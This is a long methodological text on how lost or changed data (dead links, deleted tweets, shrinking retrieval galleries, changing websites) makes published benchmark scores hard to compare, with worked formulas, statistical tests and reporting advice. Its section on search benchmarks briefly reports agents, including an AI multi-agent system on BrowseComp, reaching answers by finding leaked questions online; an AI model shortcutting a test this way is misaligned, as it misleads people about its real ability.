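Scores that depend on the balance between classes, such as the F1 score Klubička and Fernández used for hate speech, can move much further. Suppose a test set has 1,000 hateful tweets and 9,000 others, and a classifier flags 700 of the hateful ones and 300 of the others. Then 70% of the flagged tweets are hateful, and the classifier finds 70% of the hateful tweets, so its F1 is 0.70. If moderators remove half the hateful tweets at random and none of the others, the classifier flags 350 hateful tweets and the same 300 others. Only 54% of the flagged tweets are then hateful, and F1 falls to 0.61, although the classifier labels every remaining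 tweet as it did before.

In 2018 the Kinetics team tested an I3D model on the test split of Kinetics-600 and got 71.7%. When they added a second set of held-out clips, the model's combined score was 69.7%, so the added clips must have been considerably harder. No clips had disappeared, but sets chosen by the same people for the same purpose can still differ in difficulty by more than two points.

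### What the AudioSet comparison measured

Papers also use different snapshots of AudioSet. *AudioTagging Done Right* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of methods for recognising sounds, listed the data behind six earlier systems. Their training sets ranged from 1,803,891 to 2,063,949 clips, and their evaluation sets from 17,967 to 20,371. The original evaluation set had 20,383 clips.

The usual score on AudioSet is mean average precision, or mAP. For each of the 527 kinds of sound, the model ranks all the test clips by how likely they are to contain it, and the score is higher the closer the correct clips are to the top. The mAP is the average of these scores over all the sounds. Li and colleagues argue that differences in the test set could cause "severe fluctuations" in mAP, because one group might download more of the badly labelled clips than another.

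They divided the data by Google's ratings of label quality and found that mAP varied between the parts. They didn't delete any clips and score the same model again. A copy with a different share of badly labelled clips would probably get a different score, but the experiment doesn't show how much scores differ between real copies.

The published scores don't show how much the missing clips change mAP, because the systems also differ in model and training. The system with the smallest evaluation set has the highest mAP, 0.450, and the one with the largest has 0.415. Three of the systems have identical counts, 19,185 evaluation clips and 1,953,082 training clips, so they probably used the same copy of the dataset, but their scores still range from 0.392 to 0.448. Li and colleagues sensibly released the labels of the test set they used.

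The problem persisted four years later. *AD-Mamba* (October 2026) uses a publicly available copy of AudioSet with 1,912,134 training clips and 18,884 evaluation clips. The paper calls this the official evaluation set, but it is 7.4% smaller than the original. It has three fewer clips than the 18,887 that Li and colleagues list for PANNs, a 2019 system, so both may come from the same early download. Using an old shared copy keeps the set stable, but readers who take "official" literally would assume that no clips are missing.

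### Retrieval with fewer wrong answers

In a retrieval test, the model gets a query, such as the caption "a baby cries while a woman speaks", and has to find the matching clip in a gallery. The score is usually recall at 1, the share of queries for which the model ranks the correct clip first, or recall at 10, the share for which it ranks the correct clip in the top ten.

Even random loss of clips raises the score on a test that uses captions to retrieve clips. Each missing clip was a wrong answer for every other clip's captions, so the remaining queries have fewer wrong answers and are easier. The missing clip's captions also disappear from the queries, but this does little harm if the loss is random.

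The size of the effect can be worked out from the ranks. If the correct clip was third, two wrong clips were ahead of it, and it moves up to first only if both disappear. Suppose a share *q* of the gallery disappears at random, and *P*(*r*) is the share of queries for which the correct clip was at rank *r*. For the queries whose correct clip survives, the new recall at 1 is close to

*P*(1) + *P*(2) × *q* + *P*(3) × *q*² + …

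or the sum over all ranks *r* of *P*(*r*) × *q*^(*r*−1).

AudioCaps officially has 975 test clips, but the evaluation in *ImageBind* (2023), a model that handles images, text and sound together, used 796. In a gallery of 796, 18.4% of the original wrong answers are missing. Take a model with the correct clip at rank 1 for 40% of the captions, at rank 2 for 15% and at rank 3 for 8% (these are illustrative figures). On the smaller gallery its recall at 1 becomes

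40% + 15% × 0.184 + 8% × 0.034 = 43.0%

Lower ranks can add at most another 0.2 points. The model has gained about three points without any improvement.

Recall at 10 rises too. A clip at rank 11 gets into the top ten if at least one of the ten clips ahead of it disappears, and with 18.4% of the gallery gone, the chance of that is 87%.

Many papers claim progress on gains of less than three points. *Fusion Embedding* (July 2026) tests on 883 AudioCaps clips and calculates a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so it treats differences under about two points as a tie. The gallery effect could push tied scores further apart than that.

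The gallery of 796 is one of many. Groups that downloaded AudioCaps themselves had 957 test clips in *On Metric Learning for Audio-Text Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2022) and 912 in *Killing two birds with one stone* (2023). The smaller galleries probably have another origin. *Learning Audio-Video Modalities from Image Captions* (2022) started from an earlier team's selection of AudioCaps clips that don't overlap with VGGSound, another set of YouTube clips, and had 778 test clips after removing dead videos. *Audio-text Retrieval in Context* (2022) uses 816 clips from earlier work, and the 796 in *ImageBind* may well be the same selection after a different number of videos had disappeared.

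If so, most of the gap between 975 and 796 comes from a deliberate choice and only a small part from link rot. The smaller gallery is easier either way. Three points is a rough estimate, because the formula assumes random removal and clips that overlap with VGGSound may not be typical.

The 778-clip test set is also a real example of scores changing with the clips. The 2022 paper compares its model with an older system, using new scores that the system's makers supplied for this test set. According to a note under the table, these are higher than the scores in the older system's own paper. The new scores were 24.3% for recall at 1 and 72.1% for recall at 10, and *ImageBind* later reprinted both next to its own results on 796 clips.

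Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-SID*, call the sets of 975 and 796 clips "different evaluation universes". They plan to list the clips still available and rerun every earlier system on them.

Experiments that change only the gallery confirm how sensitive these scores are. *AcrossPlace* (2026), a November benchmark on recognising places, kept the model and 500 queries fixed and enlarged the gallery:

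| Places in the gallery | Text-to-image recall at 1 |
|---|---|
| 500 | 14.67% |
| 1,000 | 10.03% |
| 2,000 | 6.87% |
| 4,000 | 4.85% |
| 8,425 | 2.87% |

In the table, each halving of the gallery, from 4,000 to 2,000 to 1,000 to 500, raised the score by 42% to 46% of its previous value.

The effect looks similar in other fields. In simulations of identifying people from body measurements, *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) found that the share of correct first guesses falls linearly with the logarithm of the gallery size, from about 58% with 1,000 people to under 15% with 64,000, or a little over seven points per doubling. At that slope, cutting a gallery by 18.4% would add about two points, not far from the three in the AudioCaps example.

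The size of the gallery can also change the gap between two methods. *Beyond Full-Context Accuracy* (2026) tests models that guess from brain recordings which of 200 pictures a person was looking at. Methods that match all the recordings to the pictures jointly do better than methods that treat each recording separately. Adding 1,800 unused pictures to the gallery shrank this advantage considerably, especially for methods that rely on every picture belonging to exactly one recording.

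To save time, recommender-system researchers often shrink the candidate set deliberately, ranking the correct product against a random sample of the catalogue. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) discusses earlier findings that the resulting scores are inconsistent with those from the full catalogue. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) found that sampling can change the order of the systems, and that larger samples agree better with the full ranking. Link rot usually leaves most of the gallery in place, so its effect should be milder than that of a small sample.

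The formula for recall at 1 assumes one correct answer per query, but some tests have several. SHS100K, for example, tests whether a system can find other recordings of the same song, such as cover versions. *Towards Robust Version Identification in the Wild* (August 2026) could get about 81% of the SHS100K recordings from YouTube. Link rot removes correct answers as well as wrong ones from this test, so it isn't obvious whether the test gets easier. If a song has only two recordings and one is lost, the other can no longer be a query. The paper calls its reduced copy SHS100K* to distinguish it from the full dataset.

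## Deciding whether two published scores can be compared

Scores in a results table's "AudioSet" column can come from systems that used different amounts of the dataset, though most readers never download it and assume the data was the same. Gong, Chung and Glass (2021), in *PSLA*, obtained about 94% of AudioSet for a system that recognises sounds. Gong, Rouditchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Audio-Visual Masked Autoencoder*, had about 85% for CAV-MAE, a model that learns from sound and pictures together. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Noise Reduction via Teacher-Guided Dual-Path Audio-Visual Representation Learning*, trained a similar model, TG-DP, on 67%.

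| Copy of AudioSet | Training clips | Evaluation clips |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 2,065,161 | 20,383 |
| PSLA (2021) | 1,953,082 (94.6%) | 19,185 (94.1%) |
| CAV-MAE (2022) | 1,772,023 (85.8%) | 17,249 (84.6%) |
| TG-DP (2026) | 1,390,395 (67.3%) | no count given |

The last row is hard to reconstruct. Wang and colleagues report that about 350,000 clips were unavailable and that they discarded roughly 50,000 more with missing sound or damaged pictures. Subtracting both from the official total leaves 1.67 million clips, not the 1.39 million they kept. Adding the clips they kept, lost and discarded gives 1.79 million, close to CAV-MAE's 1,772,023. The CAV-MAE team had published its list of clips, so the TG-DP team may have started from that list instead of Google's.

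TG-DP's retrieval test reuses a selection of 1,725 evaluation clips from the CAV-MAE team, and the description of the data doesn't state how many of them were still online. If a fifth had gone, as with the training clips, the smaller gallery alone could have raised recall at 1 by two or three points, going by the AudioCaps example. The reported gain in finding the right sound for a video, from 35.2% to 37.4%, is about that size. (The gain in the other direction, from 27.9% to 37.1%, is too large for this explanation.)

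A later paper can have more clips than an earlier one. *AD-Mamba*, from October 2026, used a shared copy with over half a million more training clips than TG-DP had in April.

Two papers can test on a similar share of a dataset's clips without testing on the same clips. *PSLA* treats its comparisons as fair because its share of surviving clips is consistent with earlier work, and describes this as testing on "the same subset". The previous best system, PANNs, had 18,887 evaluation clips by Li and colleagues' count, so at least 298 of PSLA's 19,185 clips weren't in that test. PSLA's single model has an mAP of 0.444 and PANNs 0.439. With different clips and no item-by-item results, readers can't tell whether the 0.005 gap comes from the model or the data.

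Image models that learn from captions, as CLIP does, have a similar problem with their training data. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained on three web collections and observed that dead links leave each group with a different version. They therefore published how many image-caption pairs they had and encouraged others to do the same. They had 9,703,885 pairs from CC12M (nominally about 12 million), 14,825,134 from YFCC-15M, and 13,775,512 in LAION-15m, their subset of LAION.

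Researchers use these collections only for training. They test on ImageNet and its variants, which they can get as files, so two groups' scores measure performance on the same photographs. A gap between the scores may still come from differences in the training data rather than the method. With AudioSet, both the training data and the test data can differ.

### Rankings that survived deletions

The best evidence that scores can still be compared after some of the data is lost comes from research on tweet search. TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, is a workshop series where many groups test their search systems on a shared collection. Its 2011 Microblog track used Tweets2011, about 16 million tweets from 23 January to 8 February 2011. Twitter's terms didn't allow the organisers to distribute the tweets, so they gave the 58 participating groups usernames, tweet IDs and a program for downloading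 the tweets.

In 2012, McCreadie, Soboroff and colleagues, in *On Building a Reusable Twitter Corpus*, reported how the collection had decayed. On 4 November 2011, 3,424,155 of its 16,141,809 tweets (21.2%) were unavailable. (Zubiaga cites the same paper for a loss of 27.3%, so it's worth taking such counts from the original.)

The track had 49 topics. The organisers pooled the tweets that the systems returned and had 50,324 of them judged, of which 2,965 were relevant. McCreadie and colleagues scored each system by precision at 30, the share of its top 30 tweets that are relevant. After all the groups had downloaded the collection, McCreadie's team downloaded it again and found that 200 of the judged tweets had since disappeared. The team removed those 200, rescored every system, and compared the new ranking with the official one.

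The comparison used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of systems and checks whether the same one is ahead in both rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. The result was 0.99. If each group had entered one system, the 58 systems would form 1,653 pairs, and a tau of 0.99 would mean that only about eight pairs had been ranked in the opposite order.

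This is weaker evidence than it looks. The 200 missing tweets are 0.4% of the judged ones, although the whole collection had lost 21%. Many of the other missing tweets had probably disappeared before the groups downloaded the collection, so no system could return them and nobody judged them. The team also didn't rerun the search systems on the smaller collection. Search engines typically give rare words more weight, so losing millions of tweets can change how an engine ranks the remaining ones. McCreadie and colleagues mention this risk.

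*Finally, a Downloadable Test Collection of Tweets* (Sequiera and Lin, 2017) measured how much of Tweets2013 had been deleted by the end of 2016. Tweets2013 is a collection of 259 million tweets from February and March 2013, which TREC participants could search only through an online service. Sequiera and Lin identified the deleted tweets from the notices Twitter sends out when users delete them. The collection had lost 18.5% of its tweets, but only 5.6% of those the judges had found relevant.

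Part of that difference arises because the judges never saw the tweets that users deleted in the first months, when deletion is fastest. The service had already dropped them. After the end of June 2013, the collection lost 13.3%, still more than twice the loss among relevant tweets.

Sequiera and Lin then ran one standard search method on several versions of the collection, using 115 topics. The score in the table is average precision. At each relevant tweet in a topic's ranked list, precision is the share of tweets up to and including that one that are relevant. Average precision is the mean of these shares over all the topic's relevant tweets, with a zero for any that the system didn't return.

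| Tweets searched | Original judgments | Judgments without deleted tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Official service (243 million) | 0.3198 | – |
| Rebuilt copy, deletions up to June 2013 (243 million) | 0.3120 | 0.3120 |
| Rebuilt copy, deletions up to December 2016 (211 million) | 0.2996 | 0.3158 |
| Internet Archive copy, deletions up to June 2013 (231 million) | 0.2951 | 0.2951 |
| Internet Archive copy, deletions up to December 2016 (199 million) | 0.2864 | 0.3013 |

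The score fell from 0.320 on the official service to 0.300 on the copy with all the deletions. Most of the drop disappears when the deleted tweets are also removed from the relevance judgments. Suppose a topic has four relevant tweets and a system ranks three of them first, second and fourth. If the remaining relevant tweet has been deleted, the system scores (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4 = 0.69 under the original judgments and 2.75/3 = 0.92 when the judgments leave out the deleted tweet. So two groups with the same tweets and the same search engine can publish different scores because only one of them removed the deleted tweets from the judgments.

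Sequiera and Lin found no significant difference between the official service and any of the other versions. They used a paired t-test on the per-topic scores and required *p* < 0.01, which is stricter than the usual 0.05. With 115 topics, a gap of 0.020 is non-significant only if its standard error is above about 0.0077. With that much noise, the test would usually miss a real difference of 0.01, so the result doesn't show that the versions are equivalent. The experiment also used only one search method, so it can't show whether the versions would rank several systems in the same order.

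Both studies suggest that deletions have little effect on a comparison when all the systems are scored on the same copy. But McCreadie and colleagues advise researchers to compare systems on the same download or on downloads made close together, and recommend against comparing later scores with the official TREC results.

### Why the order can hold when the scores move

Suppose system A gets 75.0% of the 20,000 Kinetics-400 validation clips right and system B gets 74.0%. Then 1,941 harder-than-average clips disappear, of which A had 60% right and B had 59%. On the remaining 18,059 clips, A scores 76.6% and B scores 75.6%. Both scores have risen by 1.6 points, and A is still one point ahead.

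In general, for *m* missing and *n* remaining clips:

new gap = old gap + (*m*/*n*) × (old gap − gap on the missing clips)

This formula depends on whether one system was further ahead on the missing clips than on the rest, not on how difficult the missing clips were. A stable ranking therefore requires a much weaker condition than random loss.

But the cancellation works only if both systems are tested on the same clips. If one paper reports 75.0% for A on the full set and a later paper reports 75.6% for B on the surviving clips, B appears 0.6 points better, although it is weaker than A on both sets. Comparisons between papers on a decaying dataset are often like this, and a tau of 0.99 among systems tested on one copy doesn't make them more reliable.

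Even when two models are scored on the same incomplete copy, their ranking can differ from the ranking on the full set, especially if the lead is small or many clips are missing. A's one-point lead on the full set amounts to 200 clips. For that lead to disappear on a copy missing 1,941 clips, A would have to be 10.3 points ahead on the missing clips, which is unlikely unless A is unusually good at the kind of clip that people delete. If 6,400 clips were missing, roughly what a loss of 4% a year implies for late 2026, a lead of 3.1 points on them would be enough. If A led by only 0.3 points on the full set, a lead of 0.9 points on those 6,400 clips would be enough.

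Lost data is more likely to change the gap between two methods when moderation caused the loss. If a hate-speech detector leads only because it does better on the most blatant tweets, it will lose that lead when the platform removes them. In retrieval tests, a smaller gallery can also change the gap, even if the clips disappear at random.

### Four options, from best to worst

To compare two scores published under the same dataset name, use the first of these options that is available:

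1. If both scores come from the same snapshot and the same scoring rule, compare them directly.
2. If both groups saved their models' answers for each item, score both again on the shared subset.
3. If only one model's answers are available, run the other system again on the items you have.
4. If that isn't possible either, report the older score as context and draw no conclusion from the gap.

Researchers need lists of item identifiers to confirm that two snapshots are the same, because snapshots of equal size can contain different items. Even when the items match, the scores are comparable only if the scoring rule matches too. For example, the CAV-MAE team trained its model on all 400 Kinetics actions and tested it on Kinetics-Sounds, a subset with 32 actions that can be both seen and heard. The model scored 85.0% when it could answer with any of the 400 actions and 90.9% when it had to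 choose among the 32. The competing model, MBT, had a published score of 85.0%, but its paper didn't make clear which rule applied. If MBT could answer with any of the 400, the two models tie. If it had to choose among the 32, CAV-MAE wins by almost six points.

Groups that saved their models' answers can rescore them on the items both copies contain without running the models again. McCreadie and colleagues could check the TREC ranking because the organisers had every system's submission. The shared subset may be a good deal smaller than either copy. PSLA had 19,185 of AudioSet's 20,383 evaluation clips and CAV-MAE had 17,249, so they share between 16,051 and 17,249 clips. To compare accuracy, each group needs one saved answer per clip. To compare retrieval, each needs its model's score for every caption-clip pair, so that the missing clips can be removed from the gallery.

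If a system's makers released the trained model, another group can test it on their own copy of the test clips. This is enough to decide which of two trained models is better, but deciding which *method* is better also requires training both on the same clips. *MoViNets* points out that data loss puts newer work at a disadvantage. Testing an old model on today's clips doesn't remove that disadvantage, because the old model learned from more videos. If the new model still wins, that is strong evidence for its method. If it loses by a point, the missing training clips might be the reason.

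Rerunning a system has its own problems. The main results table in *MoViNets* lists two Kinetics-600 scores for X3D-XL, the largest version of the main competitor in the table. It scores 80.3% in the team's own run, marked with a star, and 81.9% in the published result. MoViNet-A3 scores 80.8%, so which system wins depends on which X3D score the reader uses. The team's run shows X3D 50 frames of each video once, while the published score averages ten passes and takes almost ten times as much computation. The smaller training set may also have lowered the team's score, but readers can't separate the two effects from the table.

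A group may also put more work into its own method than into the baseline, or have less computing power than the baseline's makers. The basic version of Audio-MAE, a model that learns from sound alone, has a published mAP of 46.8 out of 100 on AudioSet. The CAV-MAE team trained its own version of Audio-MAE on four graphics processors instead of the original 64 and got 44.9. The best CAV-MAE model scored 46.6 on sound alone, 1.7 points above the rerun and 0.2 below the published score. The fairest solution is to print both baseline scores and explain the likely reasons for the difference.

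Some systems can't be rerun because the paper leaves out too much. Klubička and Fernández had to guess several settings when they repeated the hate-speech experiment. Zubiaga describes how Liang and Fu tried to replicate ten Twitter studies on newly collected data and could not reproduce six of the findings. The reasons included missing details about the methods, inconsistent ways of measuring, and the impossibility of getting the same data.

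If neither the old system nor its answers can be recovered, the last option is to report the old score in a separate block, with its year and number of items, without claiming that the new system improves on it by a specific number of points. If the old paper gives the number of items, the limits described earlier show how far the score could have changed.

In the running example, the first group published only the 75.0%, so the second group can't use either of the first two options. If the first group released its trained model, the second can test it on the 18,059 clips. Otherwise, the second group's 74% serves as the rerun. The second group should compare any new method with the 74% and include the 75.0% in the table as context.

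Zeng and colleagues make much of this a rule in their November 2026 plan. They plan to rerun every baseline on the AudioCaps clips that are still available, document the clips they leave out, and show the old result on 796 clips only as context. For Clotho, the other sound dataset, they stick to one version because later releases rearranged its development and validation splits.

The rule is sound, but the paper doesn't show that its own results follow it. It describes the dataset protocols as definitions, not completed work, and lists exact manifests among the things still needed for an independent reproduction. Its results table starts from a recall at 1 of 42.50% on AudioCaps for an existing model, ONE-PEACE. This matches the model's published score of 42.5%, so the number may have been copied from the older paper rather than measured in a rerun.

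### How contests handle missing items

Contest scores are easier to compare because organisers can control the timing. Zubiaga cites two contests on Twitter data in which participants couldn't retrieve all the tweets, with 10% to 15% missing in one and 9.4% in the other. Organisers usually score every team on the surviving tweets. This gives the teams the same test but not the same training data, so a team that downloaded on the first day may have had more to train on than one that joined a month later.

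One task in the 2021 LOVEU video challenge was to find the moments at which one event in a video ends and another begins, using clips from Kinetics-400. In April, leiwx52 (2021), in *[Official] Dataset Update* announced on behalf of the organisers that they had removed 943 test videos, 5.5% of the test set, because these overlapped with the training set. They had also dropped a few clips with impossible times, such as one listed as starting at 232 seconds in a 207-second video. Teams could leave the removed videos in their submissions, since these would not be scored.

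The next day a participant reported that several other test videos were unavailable, although the organisers had checked all of them in March. leiwx52 replied that these would stay in the test because there were so few. After the deadline, the organisers would score every team with and without the unavailable videos, and if the difference was major, they would count only the available ones.

Scoring with and without the missing items is a good check for ordinary papers too, if somebody still has the answers for the full set. If the systems rank the same both ways, the missing items didn't affect the ranking. The check is less useful if the teams never had the missing videos, because a team can't analyse a video it doesn't have and may lose points for that alone.

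The same participant couldn't find some of the test videos in the Kinetics-400 list. The organisers explained that the test videos came from the original *training* split of Kinetics-400 and were listed there. A model that had already trained on Kinetics-400 would therefore have seen many of the test videos, though with labels for a different task. Scores on such a test are easier to compare if each team states what its model trained on beforehand.

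### Testing the gap on shared clips

When two models have been tested on the same clips, the gap between their scores could still be due to chance. McNemar's test checks for this when the scores count right and wrong answers.

Suppose models A and B have both been tested on the 18,059 clips. On most clips, both are right or both are wrong, and those clips don't help to tell the models apart. A alone is right on 520 clips and B alone on 430, so A is ahead by 90 clips, or 0.5 percentage points.

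If the models were equally good, each of these 950 clips would be as likely to go to A as to B, like a coin toss. We would expect A to get about 475 of them, with a standard deviation of √950/2, or 15.4. It got 520, which is 2.9 standard deviations more. The usual formula gives the same result directly:

*z* = (520 − 430) / √(520 + 430) = 90 / 30.8 = 2.9

Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about four times in a thousand. The 95% range for A's lead is roughly 0.2 to 0.8 points.

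Without the item-by-item answers, a reader would have to treat the two scores as coming from separate tests. For accuracies near 75%, the standard error of the gap would then be 0.46 points, so a lead of 0.5 points would be only about one standard error, which is inconclusive, even though the models and clips are the same. Pairing the answers makes the comparison more precise because clips that are easy or hard for both models cancel out.

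The test covers only the clips that survive, so it can't show whether A also leads on the original 20,000, of which 1,941 are missing. If those clips vanished at random, A's lead on the full set would almost certainly be within 0.1 points of its current lead. B would lead on the full set only if it got at least 91 more of the missing clips right than A. That would be a 4.7-point lead on those clips, although B trails by half a point on the others. Readers can judge how plausible that is from the results of the tests for selective loss.

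A *z* of 2.9 also doesn't show how the two methods would compare if someone retrained them. Scores can differ by a few tenths of a point between training runs of the same method, so comparing methods requires several runs of each.

McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent, which is reasonable for Kinetics because every clip comes from a different video. It will exaggerate the evidence when many tweets come from a few very active accounts, or when several questions are about one film. Resampling whole accounts or films is better in those cases. McNemar's test also doesn't suit scores such as mAP and F1, which don't break down into one right or wrong answer per item. For these, one can swap the two models' answers on a random half of the items, compute the gap again, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. Search results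 have one score per topic, so a paired t-test like Sequiera and Lin's works.

### What a paper should report

Most of the difficulties in this section arise because a paper left out something that its makers had on their computers. A paper that uses a decaying dataset should include:

- The number of items in each split at release, the number the group obtained, and the number it used after discarding damaged ones. For TG-DP, these figures don't add up to the official total.
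- The download date and the source, such as YouTube or a shared copy.
- A file with the identifier of every item used for training and testing. The CAV-MAE team released one because a different version of the dataset might give a different score.
- The scoring rule, including which answers the model could choose from, the size of the gallery, how many passes over each video the score averages, and whether deleted items stayed on the list of correct answers.
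- The model's answer for every test item. For 18,059 clips, a file with the video's identifier and the predicted action takes about 300 kilobytes. For retrieval on AudioCaps, with 975 clips and five captions for each, the full table of scores takes about 19 megabytes.
- A mark on every score in the results table that the group produced itself, as in *MoViNets*, with the published score next to it.
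- For a close result, the number of items that only one of the two models got right.

Most of this information fits in a short note under the results table: "We downloaded 18,059 of the 20,000 validation clips from YouTube on 14 October 2020. The list of clips and our model's answers are in the code repository. Starred scores come from our reruns on these clips, and the others come from the original papers, which used different copies of the dataset."

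## Benchmarks that send AI agents to the live web

Some newer benchmarks test AI agents on live websites rather than on downloaded photographs, clips or posts. These agents are programs that use a language model to operate a browser or a search engine by themselves. Each item is a task, such as finding a hotel in Bali with free WiFi and air conditioning, and a person or another model judges the result. WebVoyager, a widely used example from 2024, has 643 tasks on 15 sites, including Amazon, Booking.com and Google Flights.

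Anyone who downloads WebVoyager today gets all 643 tasks word for word, so the retention of the list is 100%. But the websites are the other half of the test, and they keep changing:

- A site moves its menus or its search box, and the task takes more steps or fewer.
- The thing the task asks for disappears. The Bali task names 1 to 4 January 2024, and nobody can book a hotel for dates in the past.
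- The correct answer changes, for example because a shop raises a price.
- Somebody publishes the question with its answer, and the agent finds it.
- The site starts to turn away automatic visitors.

A score therefore depends on the date of the run, even when two groups use the same list and the same agent.

### One set of answers, judged three times

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast this happens. The benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day of backpacking. A language model judge opens the web pages that the agent cited and checks whether they support its claims.

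Huang and colleagues saved one set of answers to all 77 tasks and had it judged immediately, after 20 days and after 30 days. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% and then to 61.42%. When the team had another fixed set judged five times in a row, the scores stayed within one point of each other, so most of the 7.6-point drop must come from changes to the cited pages.

They consider this a feature because a recommendation with an outdated price is less useful to the person acting on it. But a group that stores its agents' answers and judges them a month later will get a lower score than one that judges them the same day.

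The results were more reassuring when the team ran three agents again 30 days apart and judged the answers promptly each time. Scores showed no systematic fall. The ranking by average score also stayed the same, though three agents are limited evidence.

### The effect of a redesign

On the live web, a site's design and its content often change together. Ishmam and Marino (2026) separated the two in *TimeWarp* by building an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces that imitate different eras of web design. The articles, products and 231 goals are the same in every version, so any change in an agent's success comes from the interface.

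Agents that work from screenshots proved vulnerable to these changes. Agents that read a page's text or code became brittle after extra training on a single version. The oldest interfaces can be easier for text-based agents because their code is simpler, though they are harder to navigate by eye (one puts the search box at the bottom of the page). A redesign can therefore help one agent and hurt another, which could change their ranking.

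### How many tasks no longer work

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) audited Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of web tasks, each with a recorded series of clicks. In a random sample of 650 tasks, 47% were invalid or had an outdated series of clicks. The share that had become impossible may be smaller, because a redesign can break the recorded clicks but leave the task doable.

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. It includes 167 tasks from Mind2Web, another 24 that the team rewrote, 34 from a related set called Mind2Web-Live and 75 new ones. The team promised to replace any task that stops working with one of similar difficulty, measured by the number of steps a person needs. That keeps the benchmark usable, but a score on the 2025 tasks isn't strictly comparable with one on a later version.

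The team also excluded sites with strong bot protection, such as CAPTCHAs, but *WebHarbor* (2026), published 19 months later, reports that bot detection still blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks in its experiments. Some sites have probably added protection since 2025, but blocking also depends on where a group connects from and how its browser identifies itself. *ScaleCUA* (2025) gave up on live-site benchmarks partly because researchers in China got different access with different VPN providers.

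*WebHarbor* also reports that 22% of WebVoyager's tasks, or about 141, were outdated because of website changes. That count may include tasks with expired dates. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) had two people check each of the 643 tasks and found over 75 with fixed dates. *RMSWeb* (2026) moved expired dates forward and still dropped 55 tasks as beyond repair. If the two groups don't overlap, they total at least 130 tasks, which is close to 141.

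Moving a task's dates can change the test. Akkil and colleagues point out that one team added eight months to every date, which can force an agent to click through eight more pages of a calendar. Their own version sets dates relative to the day of the run, so the Bali task always asks for a stay from 20 to 24 days later.

### Every team's own WebVoyager

WebVoyager's makers have not kept it up to date, and each team that uses it has decided for itself which tasks to drop. The first two columns of numbers below come from a table by Akkil and colleagues. The last column is the first two multiplied together.

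| System | Tasks used | Reported success | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E with automatic checking | 643 | 81.2% | 522 |
| Browser Use | 588 | 89% | 523 |
| Convergence | 640 | 82% | 525 |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | 85.8% | 545 |

Browser Use and Agent-E solved practically the same number of tasks, although Browser Use, which dropped 55 tasks, appears to be almost eight points ahead. Its score on the full set would be 81.4% if it had failed all 55 and 89.9% if it had solved them all. Akkil and colleagues think that many of the dropped tasks were difficult, not impossible.

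Counting solved tasks doesn't make the comparison fair either. Skyvern's team made several tasks easier, for instance by accepting a cookie recipe with 4.5 stars when the original task asked for five. Browser Use's team had people check the runs that the automatic judge had marked as failures or uncertain, but not the apparent successes, so corrections could only raise its score. Agent-E's team counted CAPTCHAs as failures, and Browser Use's team didn't report how it treated them. Google reported 90.5% for Project Mariner and OpenAI reported 87% for Operator, but neither said how many tasks it had left out.

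Later papers have used still more versions of the benchmark. *Surfer 2* (2025) used 590 tasks and sent the agent to Bing for every task that needed Google. *WebSight* (2025) reports a score of 68% on a filtered set of 50 tasks, in the same table as scores on several hundred tasks. With 50 tasks, the standard error is 6.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%.

When Akkil and colleagues tested Operator on their repaired version of WebVoyager, it succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported. The 18-point gap isn't a measure of decay, because they had also removed easy tasks and required the agent to use the named website, whereas the original lets it use a search engine instead. Xue and colleagues found that a program that only searches Google and opens a result could solve 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

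### When the answer is online

Other benchmarks ask questions that the agent has to answer by searching. BrowseComp, from OpenAI, has 1,266 such questions, with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. If someone posts the questions and answers online, the agent may find an answer without doing the research. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for this in six sets of medical questions. They recorded the pages that the agent Tongyi DeepResearch opened and used a language model to check whether a page contained the answer.

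This happened for 507 of the 2,089 questions (24%) from MedMCQA, a 2022 set based on medical exams, but only 23 of 2,450 (0.9%) from MedXpertQA, which dates from 2025. Older sets have had more time to spread to forums and exam-preparation sites, but age isn't the only factor, because the rate for the 2021 set MedQA was 2.7%.

The paper estimates that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, but the evidence for this figure is weak. It matches a gap on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. The agent answered 24.8% of all 149 correctly, but only 20.8% of the 77 for which its searches turned up no sign of the benchmark. Attributing this gap to leaks assumes that those 77 were as hard as the rest. The agent found a leaked answer for only three of the 149, which can explain at most two points of the gap. On MedMCQA, where a quarter of the answers had leaked, the agent scored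 lower on all questions (87.3%) than on those with no sign of a leak (90.2%).

Removing the leak and rerunning the question is a better test. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 after a check flagged 11 BrowseComp questions that its multi-agent system had solved in unintended ways. With the leaks removed, the system still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic corrected the score from 82.62% to 82.07%. Both corrections are small, but they cover only the cases that the check caught.

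*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) instead uses new questions, each of which needs at least one clue from the past 90 days. This gives answers less time to spread, but scores from different editions come from different tests.

### Checking tasks before a run

A team that wants to keep testing on the live web can check for broken tasks automatically. *PersonaTrail* (2026) replays recorded clicks on the live site, which costs almost nothing because it uses no language model. If the replay fails, a strong model is told the exact target and attempts the task, to see whether it can still be done. If that fails too, the team looks for a new target, such as a product now on sale that fits the same preference.

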